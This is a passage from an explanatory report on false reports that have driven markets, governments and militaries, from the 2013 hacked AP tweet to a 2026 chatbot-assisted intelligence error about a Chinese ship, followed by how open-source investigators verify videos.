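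The tweet came from AP's real account, so the source's reputation did not help readers recognise it as false. The same was true of the Ukrainian news site that hackers used in 2019. But the tweet had odd capital letters and said "Barack Obama", where AP writes "President Obama" or "Obama", and no other outlet had the story. The head of Eagle Intel, a Dublin analytics firm, said that his company would have published the tweet marked as a rumour.

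Traders still disagree about who sold the shares. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, thought computers might have sold in response to the tweet itself. Rich Brown, who ran a service that turned news into code for trading programs, said "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but even the slowest computer would have detected them next to "White House". Adam Sussman, a market researcher, replied that professional investors would have looked for a second report before selling. People may also have paused to read the tweet, and programs may have sold because buyers had suddenly disappeared.

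Two other mechanisms deepened the fall, and neither depended on anyone reading the tweet. Investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped, and firms that normally offer to buy withdrew their offers. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic article that puts the loss at $136.5 billion, concludes that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to tell what caused what. The case is therefore stronger evidence that automatic systems can amplify one another's reactions than that any program acted on the tweet's words.

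Anyone who sold at the lowest prices lost money, but there was no other damage. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. Three years later, American prosecutors charged two of its alleged members with a conspiracy that included a hoax about a terrorist attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*.

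### A nuclear reply to a fake threat, 2016

On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. Three days later Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry then tweeted that the story was false. Asif deleted his tweet, according to Meyer's report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Fake News, Real Consequences*.

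The article should have been easy to doubt, because its headline quoted the "Israeli Defense Minister" while its opening paragraph attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that Ya'alon had already left the post. Asif's tweet repeated the headline's version, which suggests that he had not read much further. He also had time to check it, since the story was three days old and Pakistan had no troops in battle with Israel. It is unclear how the article reached him.

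Of the six cases, this one shows most clearly which false claim an official was answering, because Asif's own words identify it. The harm was small, since a tweet does not itself move missiles and the two countries weren't in a crisis with each other. Meyer warns that the same mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. That is plausible, although a minister would then also have more staff watching what he published.

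Meyer also cites a September 2017 tweet by President Trump about an Iranian missile launch. Two days later, US officials said the launch had not happened. In August 2016, a Brussels news site reported that the United States had moved its nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. The story was plausible because experts had just been debating whether the weapons were safe in Turkey. The Russian state agency Sputnik repeated it in several articles. Meyer argues that this kind of story is hard to refute because governments often refuse to say where their nuclear weapons are.

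### The Qatar News Agency hack, 2017

In the early hours of 24 May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website and Twitter feed of the state news agency. The remarks had him praising Hamas and calling Iran an "Islamic power", according to Gulf Times' *UAE arranged for hacking of Qatar govt sites*. Qatar's government said it sent alerts within 45 minutes that the story was a hoax (The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*). Neighbouring states rejected the explanation. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism.

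These four governments acted far more drastically than Asif, but it is less clear that the false report was the reason. They acted 12 days after Qatar's denial, so they had ample time to investigate. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), published by Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the remarks a "pretext". Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for much of 2014, so the quarrel was older than the hack.

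US intelligence officials later told The Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack, which makes it more likely that the false report was a pretext. The officials did not know whether the UAE carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. The UAE's embassy in Washington called the Post's report false and said the country "had no role whatsoever" in the hacking, Firstpost reported.

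If the American officials were right, at least one of the four governments knew from the start that the remarks were fake. Even a fast correction can't influence a government that already knows a report is false. The other three may have believed the story or found it convenient. The fake remarks could still have mattered by persuading the public in those countries, or by determining when a break in relations happened that was coming anyway. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

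### The missile in Poland, 2022

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired a large barrage of missiles at Ukraine, and an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Shortly before 2 p.m. in Washington, AP sent an alert quoting a "senior U.S. intelligence official" as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. AP noted in the alert that the Polish government had not confirmed this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*.

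Other outlets repeated the anonymous official's claim, and one made it sound more certain. Reuters' *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two* (2022) attributed it to AP and said that Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intel confirms Russian missiles entered Polish territory* (2022) presented it as confirmed, but the only source it gave was AP's anonymous official. That report was timed at 21:03, which was 2:03 p.m. in Washington if the site used Kyiv time. An aggregator that collected all three reports would have had stories from three respectable outlets that all relied on the same official.

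*AP source* (Associated Press, 2022) cited a "second person" who confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck a site in Poland. But "Russian" can mean that Russia made a missile or that Russia fired it, and Ukraine also has Russian-made missiles. The second person might have been right about the wreckage without knowing anything about the launch. Software that records an actor for each event would probably have entered "Russia" in either case. The explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023 also raised the question of whose weapon had caused it.

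Officials were more careful than the headlines about saying who had fired the missile. The Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called an urgent meeting of his national security committee. The Russian Defence Ministry denied responsibility, but it would have done so whether or not the missile was Russian. Then three US officials told the Associated Press that a Ukrainian missile aimed at an incoming Russian one had probably come down in Poland (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022)). President Biden said it was "unlikely" that Russia had fired the missile and promised to find out exactly what had happened (Associated Press (2022)).

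AP published a correction the next day, saying that the missiles were Russian-made and that Ukraine had most likely fired them in defence (Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022)). No NATO country retaliated against Russia. Unlike the stories about the White House and the Israeli minister, this one was mostly true. The missiles, explosion, deaths and location were real, but the story was wrong about who fired the missiles. That error came from inside the intelligence community, which officials would normally ask to check such a story.

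### Fakes made with AI, 2023 and 2024

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a fake photograph of smoke rising beside a building they said was the Pentagon. Two tweets sent at 10:09 a.m. drew more than half a million views within hours, according to Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023). One account that spread the picture looked at first glance like a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification mark (The New Arab, 2023). The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reported that the Russian state broadcaster RT and a market-news account also shared the story.

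The picture was probably AI-generated, and it showed a rectangular building, unlike the Pentagon. Just before 10:30 the Arlington County Fire Department tweeted that there was no explosion at or near the Pentagon. The Pentagon's police joined the statement, according to Michigan Public (2023). PolitiFact (2023) counted this as a correction within 20 minutes. Meanwhile the S&P 500 share index had dipped by about 0.3% and recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

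The fall was about a third as large as in 2013, but the correction took several times as long. Traders may have learned some caution in ten years, or they may have trusted an imitation account less than AP's real one. A photograph also contains fewer keywords for a trading program to detect than a headline does. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

In April 2024 an aggregator wrote the false report itself. X's chatbot Grok generated a headline about an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv, and X promoted it in its main feed, which Mashable called the service's "front page". The feed presented the claim as news and did not show the rumours behind it, which made it harder for a careful reader to ask who had made the claim than in the earlier cases.

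There is no sign that any government reacted. Nine days later, on the night of 13 April, Iran did launch drones and missiles at Israel. Someone who had learned from the false headline to ignore such reports would then have ignored a true one. The case shows that an AI company had built a product that could publish a report of war without human approval. One case can't show how often chatbots make this kind of mistake, but researchers have since tested that systematically.

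### India, Pakistan and Iran, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. On 7 May India struck what it said was terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan, and the two states exchanged missile and drone strikes for days, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). *Four Days in May*, a Stimson Center working paper, calls the conflict the most serious military crisis between the two nuclear states in decades.

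India went to war over a report of killings that were real, unlike the events in the fake reports above. The two governments still dispute who was responsible, and at least one of their accounts, India's accusation or Pakistan's false flag story, was false. If India's accusation was false, this case would be far graver than any of the others.

Supporters of both sides spread fabrications once the fighting had begun. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found that Indian pro-government influencers openly described theirs as "electronic warfare" and that major Indian television channels broadcast unverified claims. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* tracked false claims on X from 6 to 11 May and found that they had reached millions. ISD judged claims false using media reports, official statements and notes from X's users. Because governments had reasons to mislead, relying on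 official statements may have led ISD to miss falsehoods that officials endorsed.

View counts indicate how many people might have seen a false claim, but not whether any of them gave orders to an army. Establishing that would require the orders themselves or testimony from the people who gave them. One apparent example was a viral claim that Asif, who was again Pakistan's defence minister, had told CNN that his evidence for shooting down Indian jets came from social media. Soch Fact Check reviewed the interview and found he had actually said that the evidence was "all over the Indian social media". He was citing posts to support his government's claim, not as his ministry's source for it.

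Still, a government can come to believe stories that its own side invented. Russian officials had long claimed that American missile defence sites in Poland and Romania could hold offensive nuclear missiles. According to research by Jeffrey Lewis that Jablanski and colleagues summarise, Russian arms control negotiators came to believe this claim and cited it as proof that the United States had broken existing agreements. Commanders who watch their own country's television during a four-day war would have much less time to check such stories than the negotiators, who had years.

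Some of the false claims that worried fact-checkers in the first days may also have made it easier to end the fighting. BASIC's report lists "face-saving narratives", along with outside mediators, among the factors that helped to end it, and both governments declared victory. A public that believes its side has won is less likely to demand more strikes. Commentators at South Asian Voices nevertheless consider disinformation especially destabilising in this rivalry because of almost 80 years of mistrust and the speed of recent crises. They note that nationalists on both sides trolled the international media for balanced reporting.

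Many fakes also circulated during the wars with Iran. On 1 March 2026, a user on X posted a video of a huge explosion with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV. THANK YOU IRAN!" Weyand (2026) reported that the video was from China in 2015. In the best-documented official reaction to a fake in the 2026 war, President Trump called his generals about the burning aircraft carrier, which led to a correction instead of a strike. It is still not known whether any government moved forces because of a false public report, in Kashmir in 2025 or in either war with Iran.

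### Betting on the front line

Most of the hackers and propagandists described so far wanted a political effect, but prediction markets, where users bet on future events, now also create a financial motive for spreading false reports. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket, one of the largest, had nearly 100 open bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). In the week the strikes on Iran began, users staked $425.4 million on geopolitical questions, up from $163.9 million the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026).

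Polymarket often settled bets about the Ukrainian front using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. One bet, *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, paid out if any part of a particular road intersection turned red on the map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. The red had to appear only once, so the bet paid out even if Russia later lost the intersection.

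It did appear, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there, and it had gone again by the next morning. Some of the winners had stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. A winning share on Polymarket pays $1. If it costs p dollars, the profit on each dollar staked is:

(1 − p) / p

A profit of 33,000%, or $330 on each dollar, means that p was about 0.003, so traders had put the chance of capture at roughly 0.3%. If p had been 0.5, a successful fake would only have doubled the stake. Falsifying a report is therefore most profitable when it describes something that almost nobody expects. People should also be most likely to doubt such a report, but under the bet's rules the outcome depended only on a colour on a map.

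In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and said the edit had not affected its assessments, but did not mention betting. The next day ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated. The time of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, while ISW says it happened that night. The coincidence of the edit with the betting suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one.

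This market was small, with $1.3 million at stake, but lawmakers, military staff and newspapers also use the map. Software that compared each day's version with the last could have reported a Russian advance and then a retreat, neither of which had happened. ISW now labels the map while staff are editing it and again when the day's changes are final. Readers can check the label, but an aggregator would have to collect it along with the map's colours.

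Gamblers can also try to change a true report. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) says that after he reported the impact for The Times of Israel, strangers began to email him, politely at first, asking him to write that Israel had shot the missile down.

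When Fabian didn't change the article, someone circulated a fake screenshot of an email in which he appeared to agree to the change. Another gambler offered a fellow journalist part of his winnings to persuade Fabian. A man who said Fabian was about to cost him $900,000 sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and the area where Fabian lived. One message, which The Washington Post reviewed, gave him "90 minutes left to update the lie" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Fabian kept the article as it was and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

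Fabian thought the detail was trivial until he learned of the bet, but it would matter to a defence ministry, because the share of missiles that get through shows how well a country's defences are working. If he had given in, a respected correspondent would have published the false version on a genuine website, with no hack or forged photograph to detect. Fabian worries that other journalists may accept such an offer.

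Betting companies have also moved into news. *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the Tow Center at Columbia University found at least 11 news-style accounts on X with links to Polymarket. Many of the accounts had posted false claims or claims without context. The posts almost never gave the date of the event, and some presented old reports as "BREAKING". One account, @PolymarketIntel, had posted updates on the war in Ukraine as @UAWeapons until its owner sold it. An aggregator that had given @UAWeapons a high reputation score might have kept that score for the renamed account. The Tow Center did not find that the false claims served particular bets, so the accounts may have posted them just to attract attention.

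People with secret information can also profit when it is true. One account made about $550,000 on trades placed in the hours before the Iran war began, and another made $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's leader hours before US forces captured him (OPB's *Well-timed bets on Polymarket tied to the Iran war* (2026)). An intelligence service could reasonably watch for sudden bets like these as a warning of attack. A deceiver who knew that could fake the warning by placing similar bets and losing the money.

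### When officials acted and when they waited

| Case | Origin | Did software carry it? | Who acted | First correction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House tweet, 2013 | Hacked AP account | Yes, in alerts and perhaps trading programs | Traders | 4 minutes | A ten-minute fall of 1% |
| Israeli threat, 2016 | Fake news article | Unclear | Pakistan's defence minister, in a tweet | At least three days | A public nuclear threat |
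| Qatari ruler's remarks, 2017 | Hacked state news agency | No sign of it | Four governments, 12 days after the denial | 45 minutes | A pretext for a blockade |
| Missile in Poland, 2022 | Anonymous US official | News sites relayed it | Poland called an emergency meeting | Within a day | Brief fear of a wider war |
| Pentagon photograph, 2023 | Probably an AI image generator | Unclear | Traders | About 20 minutes | A brief fall of 0.3% |
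| Iranian missiles, 2024 | Grok, from users' posts | Software wrote it | No sign that anyone did | Unclear | None known |

Asif is the only official in the table who clearly responded to a false report as if it were true. The four governments that broke with Qatar took much stronger action, but probably for other reasons. In the other cases, officials denied the story, looked into it or ignored it. That seems a good record, but several of the reports were easy to check because they concerned the White House, the Pentagon or, in 2026, an aircraft carrier, all of which belonged to the government that would have had to respond.

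Poland was a much harder test because two people were dead, Russia was bombing neighboring Ukraine, and an American intelligence official had apparently blamed Russia. Biden and his allies still waited for evidence about who had fired. Waiting was easier because NATO was watching the area closely, and a single missile in a farming village did not look like the start of an invasion, much as five missiles had not looked to Petrov like an American first strike. They also had strong reasons to avoid war with a nuclear power. A government facing a weaker opponent, as the United States did in the Gulf of Tonkin, might have been less patient.

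Officials with more time were not reliably more careful. Asif had three days and Qatar's neighbours nearly two weeks, while Biden expressed his doubts within a day. The possible consequences of a mistake seem to explain more of the difference. A tweet carries almost no risk for its author until somebody objects, and the four Arab governments could expect Qatar, a much smaller state, not to strike back. Responding to Russia could have started a war. This fits Schelling's rule that a government should require more evidence when a mistaken action would do more harm.

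Unlike Biden, traders act quickly because waiting can cost them money, and they can buy back their shares if the news turns out to be false. Military software built to react within seconds would behave more like the traders, but a country can't undo a missile strike. Even in the market, Dataminr's warning came after prices had begun to recover, so a four-minute correction was too late for those who had already sold.

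As with the military alarms, the recorded cases are mostly those that somebody noticed. The table would not include a case in which a minister quietly changed a ship's orders after reading a false post, or an analyst copied one into a secret assessment.

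## The 2026 AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned boarding and called it off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The error reached commanders as secret intelligence, unlike the hacked tweets and fake photographs of earlier years.

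### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees commando forces, and asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Signals intelligence is material from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

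CNN's sources are all anonymous, and the number who vouched for the story varies from one part to another. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that gives these numbers.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
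| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

So only one person described both the boarding party and the aircraft. Four people familiar with an episode may also have heard about it from the same colleague or read the same email, so even the best-supported claim may have fewer than four independent sources.

Schuler reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the published accounts do not name the ship. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government system. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official quoted by Ynet said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Nobody has explained why officials took a second look at the report. The Pentagon and the Pacific command gave CNN no comment.

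It is hard to say what kind of mistake this was without knowing what the cargo was. The manifest may have listed ordinary machine parts for which the chatbot invented a nuclear use, and anyone who compared the report with the manifest could have caught that. But some pumps, valves and special steels have both civilian and nuclear uses, and it may take a specialist to tell which applies. An intercepted message may also have been wrong, in which case a better chatbot might have reached the same conclusion.

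Other outlets added mistakes when they retold the story. Ynet attributed the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* said that a special operations analyst had discovered that the report came from AI, when the analyst had written the report. A summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blamed the misidentification on an analyst instead of the chatbot. Outlets in several countries reported the near-boarding, but all of them got it from CNN.

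### How the mistake got past people

Combining sources was a sensible thing to try. A public shipping record can show where a vessel has called, and an intercept may reveal who is buying the goods. But a conclusion built this way is only as strong as all its links together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the goods are of a type used in weapons work. If they are, there is an 80% chance that the buyer is a company named in an intercept, and if that is true too, a 70% chance that the company works for a weapons programme. The chance that the whole story is right is:

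0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5

These figures are invented, but they show how three fairly likely links can produce a conclusion that is no more likely to be true than false. Readers may trust the conclusion more than that, because a report that draws on both public records and intercepts looks as if two kinds of source have confirmed the same fact, as radar and satellites do under dual phenomenology. In this example, each source supplies a different link, and nothing confirms any of the links. Even two sources that agree may share an origin, because people whose calls an agency intercepts also read rumours online.

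Readers needed to see the links to judge them. An analyst who works by hand has to find each document and can cite it beside the claim it supports, but one who accepts a chatbot's finished answer may not know which parts came from the manifest, an intercept or neither. Secrecy makes this worse because officers who receive the report may not be allowed to see the raw intercepts, so they have to trust that the analyst read them properly.

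The standard format gave readers a reason to trust the report. Ynet describes it as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. In the past, an analyst who filled in the form had usually done the work it implied, so the format was some evidence of quality, but AI can now produce the form without that work. The second use of AI may also have made the finding sound more certain, as rewriting did in the tests by Belem and colleagues, although nobody outside the military knows how the chatbot worded its first answer. In 2025, Shanahan warned of a very similar sequence, in which an unlabelled machine error passes into an assessment that leaders trust.

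The claim was easier to believe because the United States was at war with Iran, and officers were looking for threats like a secret cargo of nuclear components in the region. They also faced a deadline, because the ship could reach port and unload. But they had much more time than officers do in missile warning, where Petrov had about a quarter of an hour. A merchant ship making 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, which would usually leave hours for somebody to compare the report with the manifest.

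If CNN's two sources on that point are right, officials compared them only when aircraft were already flying. There is a case for preparing and checking at the same time, because a commander who waits for certainty before calling up a boarding team may lose the ship, and aircraft can turn back. But other people can see the preparations. Chinese firms such as MizarVision already track American aircraft using public signals, so Beijing might have learned that something was happening around one of its ships without knowing why.

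The timing also bears on whether the military was lucky. If a review of the intelligence is a fixed step before any boarding, the safeguard worked as intended, though rather late. If someone happened to feel uneasy and asked to see the evidence, a different officer might have let the operation go ahead. Analysts still argue over the same question about Petrov, but here written orders and logs could probably settle it.

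### How close it came to a war

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. CNN itself wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* said a boarding would be expected to cause a significant diplomatic incident, but described the episode as only a "misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time.

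An older case supports the calmer view. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots.

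China agreed to the search of the Yinhe, whereas in 2026 the boarding party was armed and a war was going on nearby. If the crew had resisted, or a Chinese warship had come to help, people might have died before anyone opened a container. China would have had to respond to that use of force, even though the Americans would soon have found the claim behind it to be false. Unlike in Schelling's example, this could lead to war without either government fearing a surprise attack.

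### What carries over to aggregators

An analyst asked the chatbot in this case about one document. Unlike a social media aggregator, the chatbot did not collect posts from strangers, group them by event or send an automatic alert, and there is no sign that anybody planted anything. The role of the open sources is also unclear, since the mistake may have come entirely from the manifest or the intercepts. The case is therefore not evidence of how often aggregators get events wrong.

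The case is more informative about what can happen after the software has finished. Any AI-written event report could lose its source trail, pass into an official format and reach officers who do not know how an analyst made it. Here the software had mixed public material with commanders' own, better sources, and the officers who planned the interception apparently treated the result as ordinary intelligence. Sceptics argue that commanders can use those better sources to discount strangers' posts, but this case is the best evidence so far that public material may not stay recognisable as it passes up the chain of command.

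A dockworker's post about explosions would in one respect be easier to handle than the analyst's report, because a watch officer who saw the label "Local Source via Social Media" would at least know to be careful. The analyst's report apparently carried no such warning. An aggregator's alerts could pose the same problem if a government fed them into a system that also held intercepts and asked a chatbot to summarize both.

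Having a person in the loop did not prevent the error either. The analyst read the chatbot's answer and sent it on, and commanders read the report and began to plan. This looks like automation bias, but the commanders may not have known that the report used a chatbot's answer. Experiments on volunteers can separate these two explanations better than this case can.

### The school in Minab

American senators have cited two cases from the war as possible AI failures. One is the Chinese ship, and the other is a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) put the toll of the strike at more than 150 deaths.

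The reported fault in Minab was outdated data. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school, according to Military Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. A better model might avoid introducing a new error, such as misreading a manifest, but even a perfect model will put the school on the target list if the database it reads is outdated.

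The sources disagree less than they seem to about whether AI was to blame. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. The senators described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data. Both can be true if people failed to keep the database current and the software then drew on it. Shanahan also blamed people, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the military had let targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

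The speed of targeting made checking harder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. If one person needs ten minutes to check a target, checking 1,000 a day would take about seven people working around the clock, and 5,000 would take about 35.

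The ship was a single target, and officials had enough time to stop. In Minab they did not catch the error, and people died. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target there. In the ship's case, somebody seems to have done so at the last moment.

### The push for AI and the call for an investigation

The Pentagon had been urging its staff to use AI for months before the analyst's report. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released an AI Acceleration Strategy and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to The Jerusalem Post, the department promised its three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models at every level of classification in a memorandum announcing the strategy. Schuler writes that the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

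Officials defend the hurry by arguing that the United States may one day have to fight China and must not be the slower side. This is a serious argument, since an army that takes days to read its intelligence will lose to one that takes minutes. But in this case faster analysis nearly caused a confrontation with China, which the strategy is meant to deter. It is also unclear whether the strategy influenced the analyst, because intelligence agencies were giving staff chatbots well before 2026.

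The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and hold personnel responsible for their judgement in using them. But according to CNN, the Pentagon has no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Different organisations use different tools under different safety procedures. According to The Maritime Executive, sources also told CNN that comparable errors had happened before, and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

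Some variation in checks is reasonable, because a budget office does not need the same ones as a unit that plans boardings. But intelligence reports pass between organisations, and an officer in the Middle East who reads a report from special operations analysts cannot know what checks it has had unless everyone follows the same rule or the report carries a label. Proposals for such rules exist, but somebody would have to enforce them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

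Three days after CNN's story, the office of Senator Jack Reed announced that he and Senators Mark Warner and Chris Coons were seeking an investigation (Targeted News Service). All three hold senior Democratic posts on committees that oversee intelligence or defence. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They also asked whether there had been other serious failures that were not publicly known. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators accept that AI has a place in analysis, but insist that no intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, especially one that might prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary".

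They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and for a strategy that they say treats governance as an obstacle. Their standard is no errors at all, which agencies have never achieved with human analysts. A rule that a second person must read the underlying documents before anyone boards a ship would be easier to meet and audit.

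The senators' letter does not independently confirm the story, because it cites public reports for both the ship and the school and refers only to "potential" hallucination. The senators may have learned more in classified briefings. An inspector general could check the story against the manifest, the analyst's exchange with the chatbot and the orders to launch the aircraft.

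## How open-source investigators verify a report

Inspectors could check the report about the Chinese ship against its cargo manifest. A video of an explosion comes with no such document, so journalists, human rights groups and amateurs have learned to check it against maps, shadows, earlier uploads and footage from other cameras. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, gives detailed guidance to people who gather evidence for courts and may have months to do it. It separates checks on the source, the file and the content, because an unaltered video may still come from a different war.

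### Tracing a video to its source

Investigators first save a copy, since users and platforms may delete the original. Pakistan's defence minister, for example, deleted his 2016 nuclear threat to Israel, so anyone studying it now depends on copies others made. For use in court, OHCHR recommends keeping at least the web address, the page's underlying code and a dated capture of the whole page. Investigators should also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since they saved it, but not that it was genuine when they saved it.

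Investigators next look for the first upload. In June 2017 a YouTube channel posted a video, with no date or source, that supposedly showed a military convoy in Lithuania. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) explains how to trace it with a reverse image search, which looks for web pages that contain a given picture. A search for still frames from the video led to a stored web page with the title of another upload. Searching for that title turned up six copies, the oldest from the day before the channel's post. The man who posted the oldest copy had written about NATO activities for the US Army's website, so the video was very probably genuine.

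OHCHR prefers "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because the original may no longer be online or may have been sent in a private chat first. If the dockworker sent his message to friends before he posted it, one of them could have posted it first. An investigator would then mistake the friend for the witness.

The same kind of search can expose some old footage, but not all of it. In December 2016 a video with more than 45,000 views claimed to show Ukrainian troops fighting near Svitlodarsk. A reverse image search found almost nothing older, yet the video came from a Russian night exercise in 2012. The clue was a soldier laughing during the supposed battle. Bellingcat suggests imagining what a faker would have searched for, and in this case a search in Russian for "training exercises" and "night" returned the original as the top result. Fakers also flip a video, zoom in or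 remove the colour to defeat a reverse image search. Some altered footage of the 2011 bombing at a Moscow airport in this way and passed it off as attacks in Brussels and Istanbul.

A search that finds no earlier copy of a video is only moderate evidence that the video is new. Suppose half of the dramatic videos in a crisis are old, and a search exposes 80% of those. Out of 100 videos, 50 new ones and 10 old ones will pass, so one in six that pass is old.

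### Place and time

To find out where someone filmed a video, investigators match its landmarks to maps or satellite images. Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, learned to do this during the Libyan civil war in 2011, when rebels and government supporters contradicted each other about who held the town of Tiji. In *Building expertise through UGC verification*, Higgins describes a video of a tank driving past a mosque. Satellite images showed only one main road through Tiji, with one mosque on it, and the minaret, dome and a nearby wall were all where the video showed them.

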